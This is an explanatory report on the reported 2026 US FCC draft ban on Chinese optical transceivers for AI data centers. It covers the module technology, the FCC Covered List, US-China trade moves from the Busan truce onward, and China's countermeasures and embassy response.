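# China's response to the US draft ban on Chinese data-center devices, August to December 2026

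## Optical transceivers and the US list that can keep them out

An optical transceiver is a plug-in module, roughly the size of a matchbox, that converts electrical signals to light and back. Data centers use these modules to link servers and switches over glass fiber, and Chinese companies supply many of them. On 4 August 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models. China's embassy in Washington responded with a warning, and a day later Beijing announced a package of countermeasures against US restrictions already in force.

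The harm such a ban could do depends partly on how many of these modules an AI data center needs. It also depends on an FCC power that was created to limit radio interference, which the US government can now use to keep foreign electronics out of the American market.

### One signal, from chip to chip

Companies train large AI models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) at once. Some GPUs hold successive layers of the model and pass their results from one to the next, while others hold copies of the same layers, process different data and then combine their results. This produces traffic at every step of training, and expensive GPUs sit idle while they wait for data. *Opus* (Ding and Kataria, 2026), a paper on data-center networks, describes the usual layout, in which GPUs inside one server or one tightly wired group exchange data over short, very fast links. Data going further leaves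 through a network card and crosses fiber to a switch.

When a GPU sends a block of results to a GPU in another rack, the block reaches the network card as an electrical signal. At the speeds involved, a copper cable can carry that signal only a few meters before it degrades, so the card feeds it into a transceiver in its port. A digital signal processor in the transceiver cleans up and recodes the signal, and a driver circuit uses it to vary the light from a laser. *A Comprehensive Overview of High-Speed Optical Communications*, a newsletter guide by chadw, describes two ways to do this: turn the laser itself up and down, or leave it on and modulate the steady beam. Both methods encode the data as changes in brightness. Each pulse carries one bit if there are two levels of brightness, and two bits if there are four, a scheme called PAM4.

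The light travels through the fiber to a second transceiver, in a port of the switch. A photodetector there turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens it, and another signal processor recovers the bits. The switch needs the data in electrical form to read each packet's address and queue the packet for the right output port. At that port, a third transceiver converts the data back into light, and a fourth, on the receiving server's network card, turns the light into an electrical signal for the destination GPU. A route through one switch therefore uses four transceivers. In a large cluster with three tiers of switches, a packet may cross five switches and twelve transceivers.

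A module that runs at 800 gigabits per second (an "800G" module) contains a signal processor, driver, laser, amplifier, and optics for sending and receiving, with eight 100-gigabit channels side by side, according to the network equipment maker Juniper. The module maker Gigalight, in *The Structure and Principle of the Optical Transceiver*, also lists a controller. According to the vendor guide *What is optical module function?*, the controller in nearly all modern modules is a microcontroller running firmware, which is software stored in the device. Cisco (2026) advertises "flexible firmware upgrades" as a selling point of its optics for AI data centers. Much of the security worry about foreign electronics starts with firmware, because a programmable controller, unlike a lens, can take new instructions after delivery.

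Counting the modules is simple. Where the switches use plug-in optics, Ding and Kataria reckon one module for every GPU and one more for every switch port:

modules = GPUs + switch ports

A common design, the three-tier "fat tree", connects k³/4 GPUs through 5k²/4 switches with k ports each. That is five switch ports per GPU, so the network needs six modules per GPU, counting the one at the GPU itself. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 60,000 modules. At the $879 and 16 watts that Ding and Kataria assume for an 800G module, they would cost about $53 million and draw nearly a megawatt. The power figure looks about right, since *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses 17 watts.

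Real clusters vary, and some need far fewer plug-in modules. Some newer switches use co-packaged optics, meaning the optics are in the same package as the switching chip. With these switches, only the GPU end of the network needs a plug-in module, so the count falls from six per GPU to one.

### How the FCC can close the market

Electronic circuits emit radio-frequency energy, and the FCC is responsible for keeping devices from interfering with one another. According to *Tip of the Spear*, an analysis from the law firm Holland & Knight (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), most devices capable of emitting such energy need an FCC equipment authorization before anyone may import, market or operate them in the United States. This includes products that merely contain digital circuitry. An optical transceiver has digital circuits in its signal processor and controller, even though its light stays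 in the fiber. Goel and colleagues write that data-center hardware "could theoretically" end up on the FCC's security list, and they include it among the possible next targets.

Congress created that list, the Covered List, through the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019*, which became law in March 2020. The act required the FCC to publish the communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security, and barred carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on them. The first version came out in March 2021, according to *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), an explainer that the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reposted the day after the Reuters report. That version covered equipment from five Chinese firms: Huawei and ZTE, which build telecommunications networks, and Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, which make two-way radios and surveillance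 cameras.

A company spending its own money could still buy from all five firms on the list. The Secure Equipment Act of November 2021, published on GovInfo, changed that by requiring the FCC to "no longer review or approve" applications for listed equipment. The FCC released the rules a year later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023), they barred new authorizations for Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment and placed restrictions on the other three. A product without authorization cannot lawfully enter the market, so the list, which had only limited the use of subsidies, now came close to an import ban.

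The security finding must come from Congress, the Commerce Department, an interagency body with national security expertise, or another qualifying national security agency, not from the FCC itself. The law also requires that the equipment be able to read or redirect user data, allow someone to disrupt a network remotely, or otherwise pose an unacceptable risk. Guancha observes that the last ground is very broad and has let the list expand to robots and solar equipment.

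Once a finding arrives, the FCC updates the list without reconsidering it, usually on the next business day, according to Goel and colleagues. Challenging the update in court is slow because a bureau of the FCC makes it, and the agency has argued that a company that objects must ask the full Commission to review the bureau's decision before a judge can.

A listing blocks new FCC authorizations, so companies can keep importing and selling any model the FCC approved earlier. The FCC said this in a July 2026 fact sheet on robots and power inverters, and added that the listing did not affect devices people had already bought. Transceivers change quickly, and Guancha expects this exception to lose its commercial value as data centers move to faster generations.

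The exception is not permanent either. In October 2025 the FCC adopted a procedure for ending the import and sale of models it had already authorized, though owners can keep using them. In June 2026 it applied that procedure to equipment added to the list in 2024 or earlier.

Sources disagree on whether a manufacturer can update an old model in the meantime. Weaver (2026), in *The 'Covered List'*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, writes that the FCC treats even software updates as design changes, so a device still on sale cannot get a patch. But the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that a waiver allows security patches for robots and inverters, the newest entries on the list.

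### From named firms to whole categories

Until late 2025 the entries on the list named companies. Since then the FCC has added foreign-made drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots as whole categories, which the law firm Steptoe calls "a marked expansion" of the list's scope.

The change matters a great deal to a Chinese manufacturer with factories abroad, and Guancha considers how different entries on the list would affect transceivers. If the FCC listed a Chinese company by name, the entry would probably also cover its subsidiaries, so modules from its plant in Thailand or Malaysia would be barred. If the entry instead covered modules "produced in China", modules from that plant might still be allowed. An entry for "foreign-produced" modules would apply to every factory outside the United States, whoever owned it.

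Moving final assembly may not help in any of these cases. Customs officers generally ask where a product last underwent a substantial transformation, but the FCC has no such general rule. It may look at where engineers designed the product, who controls the firmware and who runs the key steps of production.

A ban on everything foreign would also hit American companies that manufacture abroad, so the FCC allows exemptions in these categories. A producer can apply to the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) or the Department of Homeland Security for a "Conditional Approval", which lets it keep getting FCC authorizations. Goel and colleagues describe the result as a whitelist and point out that the approvals expire, which leaves manufacturers "on a short leash".

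Washington can also change what the list covers through exemptions. In August 2026, weeks after listing foreign-made inverters, the FCC reported a second finding from the Department of War that inverters eligible for a domestic-production tax credit should come off the list because they did not count as foreign-produced. Exemptions can therefore determine who loses the market even when a category's wording treats all countries alike.

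It is disputed whether any of this makes the United States safer. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a shift from "specific high-risk suppliers" to entire categories of foreign-produced technology. Badgi says the consequences for national security, domestic businesses and supply chains need to be weighed.

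The security case for restricting a whole category is that listing individual firms does not get their products out of the country. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on China, made this case to the FCC in August, arguing that thousands of authorized devices containing parts from listed companies remain installed across the United States because those companies are so deeply embedded in supply chains (FDD, 2026). Rebranding is a related problem, and the FCC has investigated alleged sales of listed equipment under other names. With a category-wide rule, the government does not have to track each new name. The rule also has a second purpose. Goel and colleagues state openly that its exemptions are meant partly to encourage companies to move production to the United States.

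Weaver, a computer security researcher who also runs a small drone company, supported the ban on Huawei's 5G equipment in 2019 because telecommunications equipment has wiretapping functions by design, and he did not want a potentially hostile state supplying it. He sees no comparable reasoning behind the category bans, which treat a router from Canada, or one with an American design and American software, like a router from China. Project DISCO, a blog of the technology trade group CCIA, makes the same point about products from US allies. The president of the Technology Policy Institute (2026), writing in a personal capacity, objected that the FCC had deliberated for years and built targeted rules against Huawei and ZTE, but dropped that process for routers.

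CCIA (2026) estimates that the FCC's 2026 Covered List actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, and that the total could reach about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts the further rules it has proposed. CCIA lobbies for the industry that would pay these costs, and transceivers were not on the list when it made the estimate.

Transceivers have features that support both sides of this argument. By Weaver's test, they look more like Huawei's equipment than like a drone, because all the traffic on a fiber link passes through the modules at its two ends. But a module has no network connection of its own and takes its instructions from the switch or server that hosts it. A module that fails on command is probably a more realistic fear than one that quietly copies data to Beijing. The FCC would not have to settle the question, because the security agencies would make the finding.

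China's embassy in Washington answers reporters' questions, the foreign ministry in Beijing states the government's position at regular briefings, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls and announces most trade countermeasures. Unlike a warning from the embassy or the foreign ministry, a formal MOFCOM announcement can change what companies may lawfully ship.

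## From the October 2025 truce to the robot ban of July 2026

### The bargain at Busan

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Beijing agreed to pause its sweeping export controls on rare earths, and in return Washington dropped the additional 100% tariff that Trump had threatened to put on Chinese goods, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). China had announced the controls three weeks before the meeting. It refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in motors, drones and missiles.

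The two governments described the minerals part of the deal differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. MOFCOM committed to less. In notices of early November, it suspended the October controls for one year, along with others on battery and superhard materials, according to China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025). For controls dating from October 2022 and April 2025, China was to issue general licenses to benefit American users. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the White House counted this as removing the controls. But exporters would still need a license, which a ministry can delay without announcing a policy change.

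Much of the rest of the truce also ran for a year. From 10 November China suspended 24 percentage points of its surcharge on American goods and kept the remaining 10, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025). China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, Lowenkron (2025) reported for Bloomberg.

China also eased its Unreliable Entity List, a Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) blacklist that can bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in China. MOFCOM had put 17 American firms on the list in April 2025. According to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), the ministry permanently lifted the measures against six of them in August 2025 and suspended those against the other 11 for a year from 10 November. When the year ended, China could therefore take back much of what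 it had conceded.

### Commerce shelves its measures

The truce soon affected US policy on Chinese technology. On 12 February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had shelved several security measures ahead of a Trump visit to Beijing, then planned for April. One would have restricted sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers. The others were bans on China Telecom's US operations, TP-Link's routers, the US internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile, and Chinese electric trucks and buses. The Standard in Hong Kong ran the story as *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*.

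The truce explains only part of the delay. Two of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce undersecretary, had stalled for much of 2025, saying that the White House and the commerce secretary needed to agree. After Busan, the department's leaders told the office that polices foreign technology to "focus on Iran and Russia". In January the department removed the office's head. One source thought her successor could revive some of the measures if relations worsened after the summit.

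Wendy Cutler, a former acting deputy US trade representative, was not surprised. She told Reuters that the Chinese understood "stabilization" to mean no more export controls or other technology restrictions. She said China had leverage in rare earths and was willing to use it, which "ties the president's hands".

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, found it ironic that Washington was trying to escape Beijing's leverage over rare earths while letting Beijing gain new leverage over data centers and telecoms. David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". He was talking about Chinese-linked hardware in general, and the warning seems exaggerated for transceivers. The Commerce Department replied that it was actively using its powers against risks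 from foreign technology.

Democrats made similar criticisms, which Alper collected for Reuters the next day in *Democrats take aim at Trump for shelving China tech measures*. Senator Mark Warner called the administration's approach "haphazard and transactional", and Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee called it "appeasement". Senator Elizabeth Warren linked the decision to the removal of career officials who had worked on Chinese cyber threats. Few of the Democrats in Congress who followed the subject most closely defended the pause, and some of its sharpest critics had worked for Trump.

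### The FCC acts instead

On 22 December 2025, less than two months after Busan, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to the Covered List, which stops the agency from authorizing new models. MOFCOM called this "unilateral bullying" and promised to take "all necessary measures" if the United States persisted.

Consumer routers followed on 23 March 2026. In its fact sheet, the FCC cited the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon cyberattacks on American infrastructure, which had involved foreign-made routers. The new entry overlapped with the TP-Link ban that Commerce had shelved a few weeks earlier, but it covered all new home routers made abroad, barring exemptions, rather than just one company's.

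According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026), a Commerce office had been preparing rules on drones and small-office routers under a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains. The FCC instead added both products to its list, after security findings by an interagency group convened by the White House. The Commerce office had also been working on a rule for data-center networking equipment, which Morgan Lewis named in April as an example of what the administration might handle through the FCC next.

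The FCC was unlikely to have been unaware of the truce, since the White House had convened the officials whose findings it carried out. The administration probably found the FCC route easier to reconcile with the truce because a ban on everything "foreign-produced" does not mention China. Beijing was unlikely to accept that distinction. The FCC was doing some of the same work that the truce had slowed at another department.

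On 30 April the FCC advanced two more measures. The first would disqualify laboratories and certification bodies in countries that have no mutual recognition agreement with the United States. Manufacturers need such bodies to test their devices before the FCC will authorize them, so losing a nearby laboratory can delay even a product that is not banned. The second measure would prohibit companies on the Covered List from providing telecommunications services in the United States.

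Both were still proposals open to public comment, as MOFCOM (2026) acknowledged in its reply of 1 May. It said the measures ran counter to the two leaders' consensus and would harm American industry and consumers as well. It added that China would take "necessary measures" if Washington insisted on going ahead. MOFCOM was already using this phrase against proposed rules three months before the transceiver draft came to light.

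Also on 30 April, Vice Premier He Lifeng expressed "solemn concern" about recent US restrictions in a video call with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The Americans objected to rules China had just issued, which lay the legal groundwork for punishing foreign companies that move their sourcing of critical minerals and other goods out of China, as The Star's *China, US economic chiefs raise complaints in 'candid' call* (2026) explains. Bessent and Greer wanted companies to move that sourcing.

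### June 2026: the Pentagon's list

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May and signed no new deals. Trump then invited Xi to Washington in September, according to AFP's *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military* (2026).

On 8 June, less than four weeks after the summit, the Pentagon published an enlarged list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, known as the 1260H List after a section of the defense act for 2021. The law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 17 added parent companies and 48 added subsidiaries of companies already listed. This brought the total to 188, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). The new parent companies included Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and Zhongji Innolight, a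 maker of optical transceivers.

The Pentagon had published a similar list on 13 February, the day after Reuters reported the shelved Commerce measures, and had withdrawn it in less than an hour. According to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin's account of Alibaba's later lawsuit, the Pentagon told companies that it needed to review the latest information. That may have been the only reason, but the dates also fit a decision to hold the list back until after the summit.

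The listing directly affected Innolight's military sales, but its effect on the rest of the business was uncertain. From 30 June 2026 the Pentagon could no longer sign contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products from other sellers either. *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026), published by the newsletter Geopolitechs, says the later ban reaches components deep in the supply chain. WilmerHale reads it more narrowly and says the Pentagon may still buy a product that contains a listed company's components. If WilmerHale is right, a contractor could probably sell the Pentagon a switch with Innolight modules already installed, but not the modules on their own.

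Private data centers could keep buying from Innolight under either reading, but Geopolitechs points out that many multinationals treat a listing as a warning sign and look for other suppliers without working out what the law requires. Two other companies new to the list sued to be removed, the drug-services company WuXi AppTec on 11 June and Alibaba on 23 June.

### China's reply of 22 June

MOFCOM demanded that Washington revoke the listings and promised "firm and forceful countermeasures" if it did not. The foreign ministry used the milder phrase "necessary measures". Geopolitechs still put the odds of real retaliation at only about 30%. Beijing had protested but done nothing visible when Washington added Tencent and the battery maker CATL to the list in 2025, and it had let most US measures since Busan pass, including the FCC's. According to WilmerHale, it had retaliated in May over sanctions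 on small Chinese oil refineries. But its warnings over technology since the truce had so far done American companies little harm.

China retaliated on 22 June, two weeks after the Pentagon's announcement. MOFCOM put 10 US entities on its export control list, which bans anyone from sending them dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses). Traders in third countries may not pass on dual-use items of Chinese origin to them either. Exporters had to stop current shipments at once and could apply for permission only in special circumstances. On the same day, the Ministry of Finance told government bodies not to buy products made by 46 US companies, including Lockheed Martin, Boeing's defense business and the drone maker Anduril. The procurement ban exempted US-owned companies operating in China.

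MOFCOM (2026) tied both measures to the Pentagon's list on 25 June. It said that China had "no choice but to take countermeasures" and that all the targets were military-related.

Geopolitechs argues that the reply was calibrated and largely symbolic. Most of the targets do little or no business with China, and a US arms embargo has been in place since 1989, so the defense companies were hardly selling to Chinese government agencies anyway. A few, such as Oceaneering and Teledyne FLIR, have commercial products and some exposure to China, but little of that exposure comes from government orders. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) reaches a similar view. The Pentagon had added consumer technology and biotech companies, and China did not respond in kind, perhaps because it saw more to gain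 from avoiding a serious escalation.

The list of 46 supports this argument more strongly than Geopolitechs suggests. MOFCOM had placed all 46 companies on the Unreliable Entity List between February 2023 and October 2025, mostly over arms sales to Taiwan. Many were still banned from trading with China, so there was little trade left for a procurement ban to stop.

The Ministry of Finance left out two civilian companies that were on the same blacklist, the gene-sequencing firm Illumina and the clothing company PVH. It also left out all 11 firms whose blacklisting China had suspended for a year as part of the truce. But the new list included all six firms whose blacklisting MOFCOM had permanently ended in August 2025, among them the drone companies Shield AI and Edge Autonomy. For those six, the ban brought back a small part of a penalty that China had lifted.

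The export ban on the other 10 is harder to dismiss. It covered makers of drones, motors, radar and military vehicles, plus the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. But CISTEC, a Japanese organization that tracks export controls, notes that China had already sanctioned some of the 10. In December 2024, China had also prohibited dual-use exports to American military users, so part of the June ban repeated an older one.

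But the older ban covered only military users and purposes, while the new one covers everything these companies do. That matters for MP Materials. Its largest shareholder is the Pentagon, according to CISTEC, but the company also has a multiyear contract to supply Apple with magnets. Geopolitechs plausibly expects little practical damage, because neither rare-earth company had much chance of getting heavy rare earths or separation technology from China anyway. But the choice of targets was pointed. The two companies supply processed rare earths to makers of magnets for F-35 fighters, submarines and drones, according to Manufacturing Dive, and they were among the American companies working hardest to reduce the leverage that had pushed Trump into the truce at Busan.

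China had never before barred American companies from government procurement, though it had barred European makers of medical devices in 2025. Its export control list was already in use against American firms, 28 of which it named in January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China's First-Ever Use of Export Control List*. Geopolitechs reads the procurement ban as a warning to the many civilian American companies that do sell to the Chinese state.

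In a third document of 22 June, MOFCOM issued procedures for investigating threats to China's supply chains, which the Shenzhen bulletin reprints in full. MOFCOM can open a case against a foreign government's discriminatory restrictions, or against a foreign company that breaks off normal dealings with Chinese partners. If it finds harm, it can ban trade or impose special fees. It can also add people and organizations to China's Countermeasures List if they helped draft or carry out a foreign government's restriction. Nobody in China may deal with those on the list. The procedures took effect immediately. They hurt no one in June, but they gave MOFCOM a way to act against companies that, unlike Lockheed Martin, had a lot to lose in China.

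The sanctions were mostly symbolic, as Geopolitechs argues, though there is some doubt about this, mainly over the rare-earth companies. The sanctions still made China's next warning more believable, because this time China had acted within two weeks. They were weaker evidence of how China would respond to the FCC, because MOFCOM gave only the Pentagon's list as its reason, although Geopolitechs believes Beijing was also venting frustration over the FCC's restrictions.

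### The last week of July

On 28 July the FCC added foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots, including humanoid and four-legged models, to the Covered List. Inverters are part of the electrical equipment that AI data centers depend on, according to Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race*. The administration said that hostile actors could spy through networked robots or control them remotely, and that inverters exposed the grid to cyberattacks. There was some evidence of the spying risk in 2025, when two researchers found an apparent backdoor in a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree that let anyone watch its owners. Axios expected the ban to hurt China most.

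The FCC also presented the measures as protection for the country's AI buildout. Drones and home routers had been only loosely connected to AI, but adding inverters extended the Covered List to equipment that supplies power to data centers.

MOFCOM answered on 30 July that China would "resolutely retaliate" if the United States insisted on acting unilaterally, according to Reuters' *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban* (2026). *New US curbs slammed as act of bullying* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, uses a slightly softer translation, "resolute countermeasures". Both translations are stronger than the "necessary measures" that MOFCOM had threatened over the FCC's drone listing and its April proposals. The ministry also said that the FCC had kept escalating despite repeated Chinese complaints and "the restraint" that China had shown. It described the ban on all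 foreign products as discrimination against Chinese companies under the guise of nondiscrimination.

China's claim of restraint towards the FCC is fairly accurate, since it had answered the drone ban and the April proposals with statements. Washington saw China's wider record differently. He, Bessent and Greer held another video call that same Thursday to prepare for Xi's September visit. Bessent told reporters that he expected Beijing to "fully meet its commitments" on rare earths and farm products, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). An unnamed source familiar with the talks complained that Chinese measures created risks for American firms and were meant to deter lawful national security actions, and warned that China's "continued escalations will have consequences".

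The Chinese account of the call, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), reports "serious concern" over recent US restrictions alongside the usual promises of cooperation. Each government believed it was responding to the other's escalation, but neither called off the visit.

The United States imposed more restrictions around the time of the call. On Wednesday it had sanctioned 10 shipping companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong, alleging that they had carried Iranian oil. On Friday 31 July the Department of Homeland Security announced it was adding 43 companies to its list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. Customs officers presume that goods from listed companies involve forced labor and keep them out unless the importer can prove otherwise. The expansion was the largest so far and brought the total to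 187, according to HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* (2026).

The new entries affected supply chains for battery materials, lithium, titanium, cotton, tomatoes and other goods, according to Thomson Reuters' *DHS updates UFLPA Entity List* (2026). They had little to do with AI but were part of a broader campaign against goods made with forced labor. A week earlier, Washington had imposed tariffs on 60 economies for failing to keep such goods out, as the law firm Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) explains. The import restrictions on the 43 companies took effect on Monday 3 August, the day before Reuters reported the draft ban on transceivers.

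## 4 August 2026: the draft ban is reported and China's embassy answers

### What Reuters and Politico learned

On Tuesday 4 August, a week after the FCC listed foreign-made robots and inverters, Reuters reported that the agency was working on a measure to bar imports of new Chinese optical transceivers. The story, which Aaj TV also published as *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026), cited four anonymous people familiar with the matter. Officials hoped to publish the ban in 2026, when it would take effect. The sources stressed that the FCC could still modify or shelve it. Neither the White House nor the FCC responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

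Three of the four sources said the FCC would ban imports of all new transceiver models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, as it had with drones and routers. The text of the ban might therefore not mention China.

Politico's report was more tentative. Hendel and Desrochers (2026), in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, cite three industry officials familiar with the internal deliberations, who said the administration was "weighing" a ban and might put transceivers on the Covered List. The two accounts are compatible, since staff can draft a measure before senior officials decide to adopt it. But neither outlet named its sources, and some of the same people may have spoken to both.

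Reuters also noted that the FCC, historically an independent agency, had become easier for the president to control. In June the Supreme Court had expanded Trump's power over certain regulators by backing his firing of a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. The draft's fate probably depended on the White House, which was preparing for Xi's visit.

Observers disagreed about whether the ban would ever appear. Cignal AI (2026), a research firm that tracks the optical-component market, did not expect it "to stick". The administration had excluded transceivers from its tariffs in 2025, and the Commerce Department had shelved its own restriction on Chinese data-center equipment. Aman Mahapatra, a consultant interviewed in Schuman's *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (2026), thought a ban quite likely because the FCC had "run this exact playbook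 four times in eighteen months". The FCC had actually done so on three dates in about seven months, which if anything helps his argument. In November the agency was still considering the ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*.

### Wider versions of the story

Some accounts described a much broader draft. The Next Web's *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres* names switches, servers, storage and management chips as the most likely targets. Leong (2026), in *Trump Admin Prepares Massive Ban On Chinese Data Center Tech*, also includes servers and storage arrays, and says the Commerce Department might issue the measure instead of the FCC.

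The original reporting supports none of this. Reuters opened with the loose phrase "data centre components", but the only component it identified was the transceiver, and the only agency it described as drafting a ban was the FCC. Politico's sources also talked about transceivers. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, was forecasting when she told Schuman that switches, storage controllers and other equipment would probably come next.

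The headline of *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026), published a week after the Reuters story, got the ban's legal status wrong, because the FCC had not proposed one. In April, the FCC had published a proposal on testing laboratories for companies to comment on. If it uses the Covered List for transceivers, it may never publish such a proposal, and companies that objected would have to lobby against a text they had not seen.

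The Chinese outlet Guancha made a smaller error when it reported that the FCC would ban all new models made in China. Reuters' sources had said the ban would cover all new models, not only those made in China. The difference could determine whether modules from Innolight's factories in Southeast Asia need an exemption.

Even the accurate accounts left basic questions open. Cignal AI asked what "new" meant, since makers keep revising their 800G modules to cut costs and a revised version might count as a new model. What made a module Chinese was just as unclear. Innolight sells outside China under the brand TeraHop, and Cignal AI asked about two hypothetical cases: a TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia with an American signal processor and American optics, and an Innolight module sold under Cisco's label.

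Cignal AI thought Reuters was hinting at a rule based on which company makes a device. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) expected the FCC to extend the mechanism it had used for inverters, which depends on where a product is made. Arnold & Porter's reading fits the sources better, because non-Chinese suppliers would not need exemptions from a ban that named only Chinese companies. But officials could still consider who owns a supplier when they grant exemptions.

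No one outside the government seemed to know whether the ban would also cover the components inside optical modules. An equipment vendor told Fierce Network that a ban on finished modules would be "one thing" and a ban on the lasers in them "a very different thing" (*Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*).

### Could a transceiver spy on a data center or shut it down?

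According to Reuters, the ban was meant to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at American data centers. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, said transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and that the supply chain should be secure "from the get-go". China hawks in the administration wanted to avoid a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment was so deeply embedded in American networks that removing it was slow, expensive and incomplete.

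Reuters cited no case of tampering with a transceiver. Schuman reports that analysts and consultants considered the concern valid but "hypothetical at the moment". Some of the three feared harms are more plausible than others.

Data theft is the least plausible threat. An 800G module carries up to 100 gigabytes a second in each direction, and its small memory holds settings and identification data, not traffic. Cignal AI says that modules cannot store or analyze what passes through them. A module would also need a way to send stolen data out of the building, but the switch decides where packets go. The largest cloud companies also often require MACsec, a standard for encrypting traffic on a link. If the switch or network card encrypts the data before it reaches the module, the module handles only encrypted traffic, although it could still measure how busy the link is.

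Malware is harder to rule out. Tsukerman worries about compromised firmware updates and manipulated diagnostics. A module that misreported its condition could mislead network engineers. To infect a switch, though, malware in a module would have to get past the switch's own software, which the operator can monitor and patch. Cignal AI stresses that this equipment is not Chinese, and that modules have no outside management connection of their own. These are good reasons to think the risk is small, but they do not quite justify Cignal AI's conclusion that there is "no bona fide security risk".

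Disruption is the most serious of the three, and Cignal AI's technical arguments address it least. Encryption does not keep a module working, and a module can fail without any connection to the outside world. Operators routinely replace failed modules, but thousands of modules in a cluster may run the same firmware, so a defect in it, deliberate or accidental, could affect many at once and leave expensive GPUs idle. Operators can reduce this risk by testing updates on a few machines first and by buying from more than one maker. Such a defect would probably cause a costly outage that lasted until operators restored or replaced the modules.

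That assumes they could get replacements. Tsukerman's list of risks includes delayed shipments, which would require no tampering. Two equipment vendors who spoke to Fierce Network suspected that concern about supply was closer to Washington's real motive, and that it wanted to remove a chokepoint in critical infrastructure. Sameh Boujelbene of the research firm Dell'Oro called transceivers "one of the largest remaining Chinese positions in the AI hardware supply chain". Dependence on Chinese factories is probably a better argument for restricting the modules than espionage is, but an early ban could cause the shortage it was meant to prevent.

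The plan to cover only new models also suggests that officials did not see an emergency. Data centers could keep their existing Chinese modules and continue buying approved ones. Mahapatra saw this as a compromise "generous enough to mute the hyperscaler objection" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). He called a transceiver "a comparatively dumb device" and the near-term espionage risk from modules now on sale "thin". That assessment does not rule out concern about later generations, which the ban would affect.

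Cignal AI calls the comparison with Huawei "spurious". Huawei's equipment had external management connections, and by the firm's count only about $150 million of it was ever deployed in the United States. All the largest cloud companies use the kinds of transceivers that the ban could cover, so it is too late to secure this supply chain "from the get-go". Removing the modules would be much easier than removing Huawei's telecom equipment, because a technician can unplug one transceiver and insert another, but it would be difficult to find enough substitutes.

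Flavio Villanustre, the security chief of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman that the government should require testing and quality controls instead of taking "a sledgehammer approach". Testing would catch some problems at far lower cost, but companies would have to repeat it for every firmware version, and they would still depend as much on Chinese factories. The technology analyst Carmi Levy wondered whether the ban was just "a performative stunt" and said that Canada had become no safer by banning Huawei and ZTE. He offered no evidence for this, and evidence would be hard to find because nobody can observe the attacks that a ban prevented.

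### The embassy's statement

In a reply to Reuters on 4 August, China's embassy in Washington urged the US government to listen to the "objective and rational voices" of business in both countries and to "stop smearing Chinese companies and threatening them with sanctions". It said China would answer "any action that causes material harm" to its interests with "all necessary measures".

The appeal to business was sensible, because many of the ban's likely opponents were American. Tom's Hardware reported that by November Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, were lobbying against it. China also regularly made the same appeal when it argued against the FCC. On 30 July MOFCOM (2026) had accused Washington of ignoring "the strong appeals of industry" in both countries when it listed robots and inverters.

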